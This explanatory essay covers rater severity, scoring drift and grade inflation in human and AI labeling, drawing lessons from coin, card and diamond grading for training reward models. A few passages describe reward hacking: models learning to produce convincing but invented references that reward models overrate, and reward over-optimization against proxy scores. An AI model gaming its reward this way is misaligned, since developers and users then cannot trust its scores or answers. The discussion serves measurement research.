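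Raters don't all have to score the same answers. If Ana and Ben both score one set of answers, and Ben and Chloe both score another, the developer can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben. In the German test, pairs of raters had essays in common. To guarantee a link between all the raters, one extra rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, 34 in total.

If the groups share nothing and data collection has finished, the developer can only add an assumption. If it assigned answers to the two groups at random, it can assume that their average quality is equal and attribute the whole difference in scores to severity. That won't work when each group scored a different model, because the assumption would erase the difference the developer wants to measure. Winsteps advises checking for gaps while data are still coming in, when moving a few raters between groups can close them.

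Even when annotators are linked, the links may be too weak to give useful estimates. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five annotators per answer, with overlap across the whole pool, which is expensive for training data. A cheaper design is to collect one label for most answers and have every annotator score a common set. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large common set that covers the full range of scores. The range matters because strict and lenient annotators both give a superb answer a 5, so their scores on it reveal little about how they differ.

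The hidden check items that many projects already use could also serve as this common set. If each annotator labels 1,000 answers and everyone labels the same 50, the shared answers make up 5% of each annotator's work. In the German test, the standard error of a rater's severity was 0.30 logits with 60 scores and 0.15 with 204. Fifty answers scored on four criteria would supply 200 scores, but the precision would be somewhat lower than in the 204-score case because one person's scores for the same answer overlap in what they measure.

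### A second look at OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on data from one of OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback. Their dataset holds 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters, who scored news article summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the article and overall quality. Human writers and 17 versions of language models wrote the summaries, except for one set that reproduced the first three sentences of each article.

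At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because raters gave so many 7s. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also had by far the strongest central tendency.

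The correction changed the ranking of the models. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries of such articles, had the highest raw average, followed by a smaller model trained the same way and then a model trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved to the top, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the new leader. Models with no training in summarization stayed near the bottom under every method.

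If the corrected order is right, the raw scores understated the benefit of human feedback, but there are reasons to doubt that order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. A strict rater would then lower every model's average by about the same amount, so correcting for severity should barely change the order. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source of summaries, because a joint version that included the source could not produce unique estimates. Unless something links those separate scales, comparing averages across them has the same problem as comparing unlinked groups. They call the work a proof of concept, and its findings about individual raters are safer to rely on than the new ranking.

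### AI models as strict and lenient raters

AI judges differ in severity too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on an existing hate speech scale. Its designers built it from 11,143 people's answers to ten questions, which range from whether a comment is negative to whether it calls for genocide. In this study, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

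All nine models judged comments hateful more readily than the median person did. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B the furthest, at −1.27, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring options were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less ready to judge comments hateful, and so closer to people. A scale built only from the nine models' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, so checking only the rankings would have missed the difference in severity.

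The models also had trouble with the five answer options, which mostly ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". As a comment gets more violent, a rater should move through the options in order, so each cutoff between options should be higher than the last. The models' cutoffs were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. This happens when raters skip options, for instance by jumping from "strongly disagree" to "agree", so that the options in between are never the most likely choice. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, because raters can agree perfectly while all skipping the same options.

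Merging options until the cutoffs are in order fixes this. The scale's designers had already merged options for human graders, reducing the question about genocide to two. A developer that uses a five-point rubric with an AI judge should also check that the cutoffs are in order, because the difference between a 2 and a 3 may mean nothing if the judge treats the question as yes or no.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance, then tested 12 AI judges on student essays. Each judge gave three scores to each of 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and all but one also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges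 was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

A developer who chose a judge by its correlation with human scores would have missed almost all of this. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Scoring each essay several times with the same judge made the scores steadier but no closer to the human ones.

Sunkavalli then corrected each judge's scores by measuring the judge's average gap from the human scores on some of the essays and subtracting that gap from the judge's scores on the rest. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the gain came from the first ten. The remaining error comes largely from disagreement about particular essays, including mistakes in the human scores, which came from practice websites rather than a trained panel.

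The correction matters a great deal when there is a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 and one of the most severe judges, 56% of all essays failed even though their human scores would have passed. After a correction based on 100 essays, that share fell to 10%, but another 16% passed even though their human scores would have failed. An AI developer that trains only on answers above a certain score faces the same trade-off.

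Severity mattered less for choosing among judges. Sunkavalli ranked judges by how well they agreed with people, before and after correcting for severity, and found that the order changed no more than chance could explain, though the test could have detected only large changes.

### When one number is not enough

Giving each rater a single severity score assumes that the rater is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol's models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but applied the labels for dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. In one case, 75% of people but only 11% of the models labeled a comment about violence toward disabled people as genocidal. Strictness also varied with the group being discussed. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted,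 while most did so less readily for comments about gay people.

Severity can also vary with the quality of the work. On two of the four sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, so subtracting a constant would leave the best essays with scores that are still too low. Of the other two sets, one showed no such pattern and one showed the reverse. Rephrasing the English rubric also considerably changed how the judges ranked by strictness, while rephrasing the Portuguese one hardly changed it. A correction calculated for one task and rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

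Raters also change as they work, but the standard model doesn't account for the order in which they see the answers, and it assumes that they are all equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax these assumptions. In their model, a rater can be harsher on some people or criteria than on others, the quality of the previous item can influence the next score, and a rater's ability to tell good from bad can rise with practice or fall with fatigue. This model has many more quantities to estimate, so it suits a project with thousands of overlapping scores better than one with a few hundred.

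With little data, even a single severity per rater can do harm. Suppose annotators' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and a new annotator's estimated severity is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5. About half of the variation in such estimates is noise. The best correction is the estimate multiplied by

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

or half a logit. Statisticians call this shrinkage. As the annotator scores more of the common set, the standard error falls and the developer can apply more of the correction.

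Removing severity also leaves every other kind of disagreement in place. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model separately to scores from eight people and from 17 AI judges for the same 1,600 summaries, then measured the gaps that remained between the scores and the model's predictions. People and AI judges mostly had trouble with different summaries. The AI judges had particular difficulty judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more difficulty judging coherence. Between the experts and the larger AI models, estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation for the remaining gaps was only 0.09. A developer could use these gaps to decide which answers need a human reader.

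Correcting for severity helps more when severity accounts for more of the variation in scores. Suppose the variance in a set of scores is 1.0 from real differences between answers, 0.25 from severity and 0.75 from other error. The reliability of one score is then 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50. A perfect correction for severity would raise it to 1.0 / 1.75, or about 0.57. Averaging the scores of two raters without the correction would raise it to about 0.67, but would require twice as many ratings.

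None of these studies trained a reward model on corrected scores, so we can only infer that correction would improve training. A developer could test this by training one reward model on raw scores and another on corrected scores, then comparing both with the judgments of a separate expert panel.

### When the strict rater is right

The correction treats every lasting difference in severity as error. Suppose one annotator looks up the sources that AI answers cite and marks down answers with invented ones, while the others don't check. The correction will rate the careful annotator as severe and raise all of that annotator's scores, including the deserved low ones.

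This mistake can show up in the pattern of scores. A merely severe annotator is harsh on every answer, but this one is harsh only on answers with invented sources. The scores for those answers will fall well below the model's predictions, and the annotator's scores for other answers will fall above them. Someone should read a sample of such cases before applying the correction. The same caution applies when annotators differ because they hold different values, since the correction would pull a minority's scores toward the majority's.

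The correction also can't detect a standard that is wrong for the whole group. Zero severity is usually set at the average rater's level, so if everyone is too generous, the corrected scores will be too. The Council of Europe chapter suggests using benchmark scores in such cases. For AI labels, a developer can include reference answers graded by an expert panel and measure every annotator's severity against those grades.

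### What a model can add to preference labels

When an annotator picks the better of two answers, constant severity affects both answers equally, so correcting for it wouldn't change the result. Other differences between annotators can affect the choice, and similar models can estimate them.

An annotator may habitually favor the answer in a particular position. The developer can add a term for this habit to the Bradley-Terry formula, just as a chess rating can allow for the advantage of playing white. The log-odds of choosing the first answer then equal its reward minus the second answer's reward, plus the annotator's preference for the first position. To estimate that preference, the developer needs to randomize the order of the answers and record which came first.

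The many-facet model can also handle labels that record strength of preference, if it uses the difference in quality between the two answers instead of the quality of a single answer and gives each annotator separate cutoffs. NVIDIA's preference scale from −3 to 3 would suit this approach, provided that annotators rate enough of the same pairs for the model to estimate six cutoffs per annotator.

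Annotators also differ in accuracy. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, propose a model for two-way choices, including which of two AI answers is more truthful. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

where a is the rater's ability and d is the difficulty of the item. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the difficulty is 0 and 73% of the time when it is 1. The fuller model also allows for guessing and for a bias toward one of the two options. Han and colleagues tested versions of it on dentists' readings of X-rays and on crowd workers' judgments about pairs of sentences. Only versions that included both the difficulty of the items and the raters' biases reproduced the patterns in the data.

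Estimates of accuracy can overturn a majority vote. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer B. If the three judge independently and neither answer was the favorite beforehand, the odds that A is better are

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.60)² = 4

or a probability of 80%. A majority vote would record B. Han and colleagues recommend training on such probabilities instead of converting them into a single winner, so the developer would record 0.8 for A.

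Without an answer key, however, the model's estimate of each annotator's accuracy depends largely on how well their choices agree with everyone else's. This is reasonable for questions of fact when most annotators are right more often than not. On questions of taste, it would give people with unusual preferences less say, so a developer should apply the weights only to factual comparisons.

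## Why grades inflate and what holds a standard steady

In June 1988, the coin-grading firm PCGS declared in a magazine advertisement that the "days of changing grading standards are over forever". It was building a permanent set of reference coins, which it hoped would be worth $1 million by 1990. In the same issue, its rival NGC described its own coins as "not subject to fluctuating grading standards". Bowers (2016) recalled both promises in *How gradeflation encourages resubmissions* and complained that grades had risen anyway.

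David Hall, a founder of PCGS, later said that the firm had sold much of its permanent set in the mid-1990s, when it was about to publish a grading guide and expected the book to keep the standard steady. By 2007 PCGS was enlarging the set again because it had decided that real coins mattered more than pictures and descriptions.

In August 1990, the US Federal Trade Commission accused PCGS, which had promised consistent grading, of misleading consumers. The agency alleged that the firm's grading had been neither objective nor consistent, according to a copy of its press release that a collector later posted in the forum thread *Inflated priced pcgs coins/Collectors will be in for a rude awakening?*. PCGS settled without admitting a violation. The settlement barred it from making false claims about its objectivity, its consistency or how easily owners could sell its coins, according to the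 FTC's *1990 Annual Report* (1991). For two years, PCGS also had to warn in its advertising that certification did not protect buyers from the normal risks of a volatile market.

The case involved inconsistent grading, not grade inflation. Grades inflate when the same quality earns a higher grade than it used to. A grader who errs upward as often as downward is inconsistent but doesn't raise the average grade.

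### Counting the same coin twice

Bowers's most striking evidence of grade inflation comes from proof Morgan dollars, which were struck specially for collectors. In the 1980s, an investor paid $100,000 for the only one that a leading service had graded Proof 68. By 2016, PCGS and NGC together had graded more than 350 as Proof 68 or better.

The two numbers measure different things. One covers a single grade from one service, and the other combines two services and includes higher grades. Owners also kept sending in coins that no service had seen in the 1980s, and some of those may have deserved a 68 all along.

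The firms also count some coins more than once, as PCGS warns readers. When a dealer breaks a coin out of its holder to try for a higher grade, the old grade stays in the firm's published count unless the dealer returns the old label. The Philadelphia Mint struck only 880 Morgan dollars in 1895, all of them proofs, yet the combined count from PCGS and NGC is 20% higher, according to Heritage Auctions' *1895 Morgan Dollar, PR64* (2026). If the mintage figure is right, at least 176 of the entries are repeats.

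Numismatic News' *Crack-outs skew coin ‘pop’ reports* gives an example of 40 coins graded 64. The owners of five of them resubmit them until each gets a 65 on the 15th try. The published count then shows 110 coins at 64, when only 35 remain. Certified Collectibles Group's *A Closer Look at Population Reports* also describes one or two dealers who withheld labels so that nobody else would know how rare certain coins were.

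PCGS says that changes in its overall totals exclude coins graded more than once, but it can exclude only the repeats it recognizes, and it is still finding more. In PCGS's *Cleaning up the Population Report, March Update* (2026), a research manager announced the removal of 67 certificates, including six for a single 1865 two-cent piece.

Bowers may still be right that standards loosened, but the counts don't show whether they did. A better test would have the firms regrade coins still in their 1980s holders, without showing the graders the old grades. Dealers have had decades to resubmit the most promising coins from those holders, so those that remain should be weak for their grade. If many still received higher grades, looser standards would be the likely reason.

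### Three reasons grades rise

Grades can rise because graders lower their cutoffs, because owners resubmit items and keep only the favorable results, or because the items are better than before. Only lower cutoffs are a change in the standard. Grading old items again, without showing graders the earlier result, helps to tell the three apart:

| Why grades rose | What tends to happen when graders score an old item again |
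|---|---|
| Graders lowered their cutoffs | It gets a higher grade than before |
| Owners resubmitted items until they got a high grade | An item with a lucky grade gets a lower one |
| New items are better | It gets the same grade as before |

A change in the mix of items can by itself have a large effect on the share of top grades. cllct's *How many cards grade as PSA 10?* (2025) reports that PSA gave its top grade to 43% of the 8.9 million cards it graded in the first half of 2025. Across the card-grading industry, top grades went to 50% of cards in the category that includes Pokémon and other trading-card games, and to 34% of sports cards. If the first category grew from 30% to 70% of all submissions, the overall share of top grades would rise from about 39% to 45% without any grader changing a cutoff.

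Owners also tend to submit their better cards because grading costs money, as Jin and colleagues point out. If owners get better at spotting flaws before they pay, the share of top grades will rise again.

### Submitting a coin until its grade goes up

Suppose a coin has a 20% chance of getting a higher grade each time its owner submits it. Over five submissions, it has a 67% chance of at least one upgrade (1 − 0.8⁵), even though the graders haven't changed their standard. Once the coin is upgraded, the owner has no reason to submit it again, although it would have an 80% chance of returning to its old grade.

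Resubmitting a coin is most attractive when a slightly higher grade adds a lot to its price. If each try has a 20% chance of an upgrade, an upgrade takes five submissions on average, which costs $250 at an illustrative fee of $50. If the higher grade adds $10,000 to the price, even a coin with a 1% chance is worth resubmitting, because an upgrade costs $5,000 on average. Grades are therefore most likely to be too high where they matter most to buyers.

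Some dealers have made a business of getting coins upgraded. In a 2010 column, *The PCGS SecurePlus Program, Part 2*, Reynolds described one who spent about $25,000 a month on grading fees and earned 80% of his income from upgrades.

Selective resubmission may eventually loosen the standard. An excellent 64 that is upgraded by chance becomes a poor 65. If graders learn what a 65 looks like partly from coins already in 65 holders, they will see more of these poor examples over time and may start to accept them. Checking against reference coins from before the resubmissions would guard against this.

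In 2010, PCGS introduced SecurePlus, a service that scanned each coin so that the firm could recognize it later. PCGS said that graders would still judge a returning coin without knowing its history. Only the verifier, who finalizes the grade, would learn that PCGS had graded the coin before and could compare it with the old photographs. The grade could still rise if the staff thought it should. Several dealers told Reynolds that PCGS should scan all rare coins, because owners of most coins could avoid the scan by using the ordinary service.

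A grading firm that recognizes resubmitted coins could base each coin's grade on all its results so far. A coin graded 64 four times and 65 once would then remain a 64. Resubmitting a coin would make its grade more accurate but, on average, no higher.

### Who pays the grader

A coin's owner usually pays for the grade and wants a high one, while a future buyer needs an accurate grade but pays the grader nothing. Card-grading firms charge the same fee whatever grade they give, which removes the most obvious reason to grade generously. But an owner who dislikes a grade can try another firm next time, and Bowers points out that resubmissions earn a firm several fees for one coin.

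Sellers who grade their own goods have an even stronger motive to inflate grades. In the same year as the PCGS case, the FTC settled with Security Rare Coins, a New York seller it had accused of overgrading coins by at least one grade. Independent grading reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

People in the diamond trade complain openly about lenient laboratories. Donald Palmieri, who ran a New York laboratory, told the trade magazine JCK that dealers regularly asked him to grade stones a certain way in return for their business. He said he refused but believed that other laboratories agreed. His competitors might dispute that, but JCK's *Labs Grade Diamonds, But Who Grades the Labs?* also describes two laboratories' reports on the same two-carat stone. One laboratory's grades implied a price of about $11,200, and the more lenient laboratory's implied about $14,000.

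Dealers partly correct for this by paying as much as 30% less for stones with reports from the lenient laboratory. In this example, a 20% discount would cancel the difference exactly. A shopper who doesn't know about the discount may still think a stone with the lenient report is a bargain.

JCK also sent one diamond to four leading laboratories. All four gave it the same clarity grade. Three gave it the same color grade, and the fourth rated its color one grade higher. This is reassuring about those laboratories, but the test used a single stone and provides little evidence about laboratories with worse reputations.

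Credit ratings offer stronger evidence that who pays for a grade affects it. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it switched. Evidence that issuers shop around for ratings is weaker. Jin and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Cantor and Packer examined agencies that issuers could choose to hire in addition to the two main ones, and found only limited evidence that this choice explained differences in ratings.

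A guarantee can make overgrading expensive for a grading firm. According to CoinWeek's *PCGS SecurePlus Explained*, if PCGS decides that it overgraded a coin, it compensates the owner or buys the coin at a price that reflects the original grade. This gives PCGS a reason to avoid individual mistakes, but it protects less well against gradual inflation, because PCGS itself decides whether a coin is overgraded. If its standard has loosened since it graded the coin, the old grade will look correct or even strict, and PCGS will owe nothing.

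### A standard that seems to have held

PSA's card grades suggest that inflation isn't inevitable. Experienced dealers told Jin and colleagues that PSA's standard had stayed stable. The firm had a quickly growing business to protect and didn't want to anger the owners of cards it had already graded. It also had a warning from the coin trade. Jin and colleagues report that a major certifier raised the top of its scale from 60 to 64 in the 1970s, which upset the market and may have contributed to a decline in trading.

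The researchers argue that PSA wouldn't have made a change too small for the market to notice, because it couldn't have gained from one. This is a good argument against deliberate loosening, but graders can also drift unintentionally. Dealers wouldn't reliably notice a small drift, since the dealers in the card experiment made grading errors at least as large as PSA's.

PSA has since changed its written rules. *PSA Changes Official criteria in Grading Scale for PSA 10* (brad31, 2025) pointed out in February 2025 that the firm had altered its centering rule for a 10 without announcing it. The limit for the front of a card went from 60/40 to 55/45, according to The Grading Club's *PSA's Updated Grading Standards*. The old limit let one border be one and a half times as wide as the border opposite it, and the new limit allows less difference. Graders may already have been applying something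 close to the new limit, and grades can also change while the written rule stays the same, so the rule alone doesn't prove whether grades have changed.

### Scoring old papers again

Testing organizations measure drift by having current raters score papers that earlier raters already scored. If the old papers are mixed in with new ones, raters can't treat them differently. Hall said PCGS did something similar in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when it submitted test coins to its own graders without telling them and analyzed the grades.

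The comparison is easy to get wrong when most essays deserve the same score. Suppose raters score essays 1 or 2, 90% of the essays deserve a 2, and every rater gives the right score 90% of the time. Out of 100 essays, about 9 of the 90 good ones and 9 of the 10 weak ones will get a 1, so about half of the essays scored 1 will deserve a 2.

Suppose the testing organization takes 50 essays that got a 1 and 50 that got a 2, and gives them to new raters who are no more lenient than the old ones. About 25 of the 1s become 2s, but only five or six of the 2s become 1s. The average score rises from 1.5 to about 1.7, so the new raters wrongly appear more lenient. If the organization had instead chosen 18 essays with a 1 and 82 with a 2, to match the original proportions, about nine essays would have moved in each direction and the average would have stayed the same.

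*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that how an organization selects old papers can distort both the change in average score and the rate of exact agreement. But organizations often need to include extra papers with rare scores so that they have enough of them to find out what raters are doing wrong.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested a solution that uses second scores from the original session. For essays that first got a 1, the method compares second raters' scores from that session with current raters' scores. For example, if half of these essays got a 2 from second raters then and half get a 2 now, there is no sign of drift. The method makes this comparison separately for each original score and then combines the results.

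The researchers tried it on simulated scores, where they could set the exact amount of drift. With no drift, the usual test raised far too many false alarms when samples had equal numbers of each score. The new tests raised false alarms only about 1 to 2% of the time on average, however the papers were selected. They almost always detected a shift in severity of one standard deviation of essay quality, but with only 50 papers they often missed smaller shifts.

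Careful scoring programs may drift very little. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes a study by three of the company's researchers, who compared raters' scores with experts' scores on check responses from 2016 to 2018. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter for short English answers. For essays, it became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The overall effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

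The total is small partly because drifts in opposite directions canceled out, so a developer should check each quality separately. The company was also studying its own work. Still, essay scoring avoids some of the pressures on coin grades, because a student can't submit the same essay five times and keep the best score, and a rater earns no more for giving generous scores.

### When better AI answers reach the top of the scale

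AI models keep improving, so higher scores for their answers may be entirely deserved. The problem is that a fixed scale eventually runs out of room. Suppose an answer gets a 5 if a rater perceives its quality as at least 80, with each lower grade covering 20 points. If the perceived quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 10, steady improvement in the model gives these results:

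| Average quality of the model's answers | Share that get a 5 | Average score | Chance that two answers both get a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 16% | 4.00 | 3% |
| 80 | 50% | 4.48 | 25% |
| 90 | 84% | 4.84 | 71% |
| 100 | 98% | 4.98 | 96% |

Each model is 10 points better than the last, but the gain in average score shrinks from 0.48 to 0.36 and then to 0.14. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. By the last row, a developer would probably conclude that progress had almost stopped, and the scores could rarely show which of two answers was better. Retraining the annotators wouldn't help, because they are applying the scale correctly. As with outdated reference examples, the remedy is to add a grade at the top or ask annotators to compare answers.

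Annotators can also hide progress by becoming stricter. After months of reading excellent answers, they may give a 4 to an answer that would once have earned a 5. The average score could then stay at 4.0 for years while the models improved, with no bunching at the top of the scale to warn the developer. Rescoring old answers would reveal this drift, because their scores would fall.

### When approval pays

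A developer that buys training labels wants them to be accurate, much as an investor wants an accurate credit rating. But the people who produce and check the labels may have other incentives. Suppose a labeling company's own reviewers decide which labels are good enough, and the developer pays only for those. Each rejection costs the company money, so its reviewers have a reason to pass doubtful work. The share of labels that pass could rise from 90% to 97% even if the labels were no better.

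A similar conflict arises when the team that built a model also chooses and supervises the people who judge it. Annotators who know which answers came from the new model may guess that their employer hopes it will win. These effects are predicted from the incentives rather than measured, but the precautions take little effort. A developer can hide which model wrote each answer, have someone outside the project check a random sample of scores, and treat overly generous scores as seriously as overly strict ones.

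Paying annotators the same amount whatever score they give also makes sense, but the card-grading firms' flat fees show why this may not be enough. A labeling company still wants its contract renewed, and if renewal depends on how pleased the developer is with the scores, the company has the same reason to score generously as a laboratory that wants a dealer's business. The developer could instead base renewal on the company's accuracy on hidden check items that the developer chose.

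### Picking the best of many answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to the same question, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring one to show to a user or use as a training example. This resembles resubmitting an item for grading, except that the developer scores several answers once each instead of scoring one item repeatedly. In both cases, the highest score tends to be too high, because choosing it favors scores that were raised by error.

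If all the answers are equally good and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the top answer's score is too high by an average of about 1.0 standard deviation of error with four answers, 1.8 with 16, and 2.5 with 100.

Usually the answers also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Under the same assumptions about the errors, and if quality is also normally distributed, the expected real lead is

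expected lead in quality = reliability × lead in score

Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point, which gives a reliability of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will, on average, score about 2.5 points above the average answer but be only about 1.25 points better. It is still a good choice, but it would be a mistake to record its score as its quality, or to compare that score with the score of an answer that wasn't selected for scoring highest.

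Picking the highest-scored answer is more dangerous when the reward model makes rare, large errors. Suppose it badly overrates one answer in 100, perhaps because that answer contains convincing but invented references. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 4% with four candidates and 63% with 100, and the overrated answer will probably win. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it also teaches the language model to produce more such answers.

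In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem, known as reward over-optimization, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized answers to score highly with the smaller models. With more optimization, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, so the smaller models' scores were least reliable after the heaviest optimization.

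To measure how good the winning answer really is, a developer needs a new score whose errors are independent of the first score's. New annotators who don't know that the answer won can provide one. Rerunning the same reward model usually can't, because it will give the answer the same score. A different AI judge helps only if its errors differ from the reward model's.

Developers can also select among whole models in this way. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site converts their votes into ratings. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had a typical error of 10 points,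 the highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was. Developers also learn from private tests, so some of the improvement may be real. A leaderboard can remove the part due to luck by rating the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice.

### A drift check for AI labels

A labeling project can borrow the testing organizations' method almost unchanged. It should save several hundred answers from its first months, each with scores from two independent annotators, and mix some of them into current work at regular intervals. The second scores show how much annotators differed before any drift could occur. The project should leave out answers that may go out of date.

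The number of old answers to score again depends on the smallest change the developer needs to detect. Suppose the differences between two scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale. If the old answers are a representative sample, the developer needs to score about 200 of them again for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points, and about 800 for a shift of 0.1 points. The developer should divide these among many annotators, so that one unusually strict person's scores aren't mistaken for a change in the whole group.

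If the check shows a shift, the developer can compare annotators who scored answers in both periods with their own earlier work, to find out whether they have changed or whether new annotators have joined with a different standard. If the returning annotators are steady, the new ones probably need training or need their scores corrected for severity.

AI judges need the same check. A judge can't drift if its model and instructions stay the same, but replacing it with a newer model may suddenly change the standard. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that their method also applies when one automated scoring system replaces another. Before switching, the developer can run both judges on the saved answers and compare their scores. If the new judge gives higher scores, the developer will know not to mistake the next rise in scores for an improvement in the model being graded.

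## When consistent labels still measure the wrong thing

A drift check compares today's annotators with earlier ones, so it can't detect a mistake that both groups made. Agreement statistics and severity corrections have the same weakness because they also compare ratings with other ratings. Labels can therefore be consistent across annotators and over the years even when they favor the wrong answers.

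A training course could make labels more reliable but less valid. Suppose raters score answers for accuracy, and real accuracy and random error each contribute a variance of 1 to their scores. The course teaches raters to reward thorough answers, but all its examples of thoroughness are long. Afterward, length contributes a variance of 2, although it is unrelated to accuracy in these answers.

| | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of one rater's scores with accuracy | Correlation of ten raters' average with accuracy |
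|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| After the course | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

A manager who tracked only agreement between raters would call the course a success. Hiring more raters wouldn't fix this, because averaging their scores removes random errors but not their shared preference for length. Even the average of a thousand raters' scores would correlate with accuracy at no more than 0.58.

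### Citations that support nothing

Public votes on AI answers contain errors of this kind. On Search Arena, visitors compare answers from AI systems that search the web and cite what they find. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated how different kinds of citation affected the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim beside them and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either figure means that one more unit of citations raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

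A reward model trained on these votes would score irrelevant citations almost as highly as relevant ones, so the language model would get little extra reward for finding a source that supports its claim.

Voters who know the field seem harder to mislead. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, and reports that they preferred answers with relevant, correctly attributed citations. Length also influenced their votes less, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on the general site Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. The sites attract different questions, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

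In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers. They controlled for the models that wrote the answers, the subject, and how much content each answer had that the other lacked. Length then had no significant effect. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

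Hou and colleagues also gave the pairs to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favored longer answers. An instruction meant to counter length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's decisions, so a warning in the guidelines may not remove a bias.

### Labels with no opinion behind them

Some labels don't reflect any opinion, right or wrong. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next. They apparently had no opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators do this too, and that developers should find out whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.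 They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | What the annotator does | One person's scores for the same AI reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but answers because the task requires it | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 90 and 59 for a reply that suggested dropping the subject of slavery | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
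| Measurement artifact | Misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Use it for training |

Four proposed tests help distinguish coherent views from non-attitudes, preferences constructed during labeling, and careless reading. A temporal test repeats an item later, and large changes in answers to trivial items suggest non-attitudes. A framing test rewords the question, and large changes suggest that annotators are constructing their preferences. An order test swaps the positions of two answers to catch people who aren't reading carefully. A cross-item test checks whether someone answers several items about the same value, such as privacy, coherently.

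The researchers applied the temporal test to PRISM, the public collection of chatbot ratings that supplied the examples in the table. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

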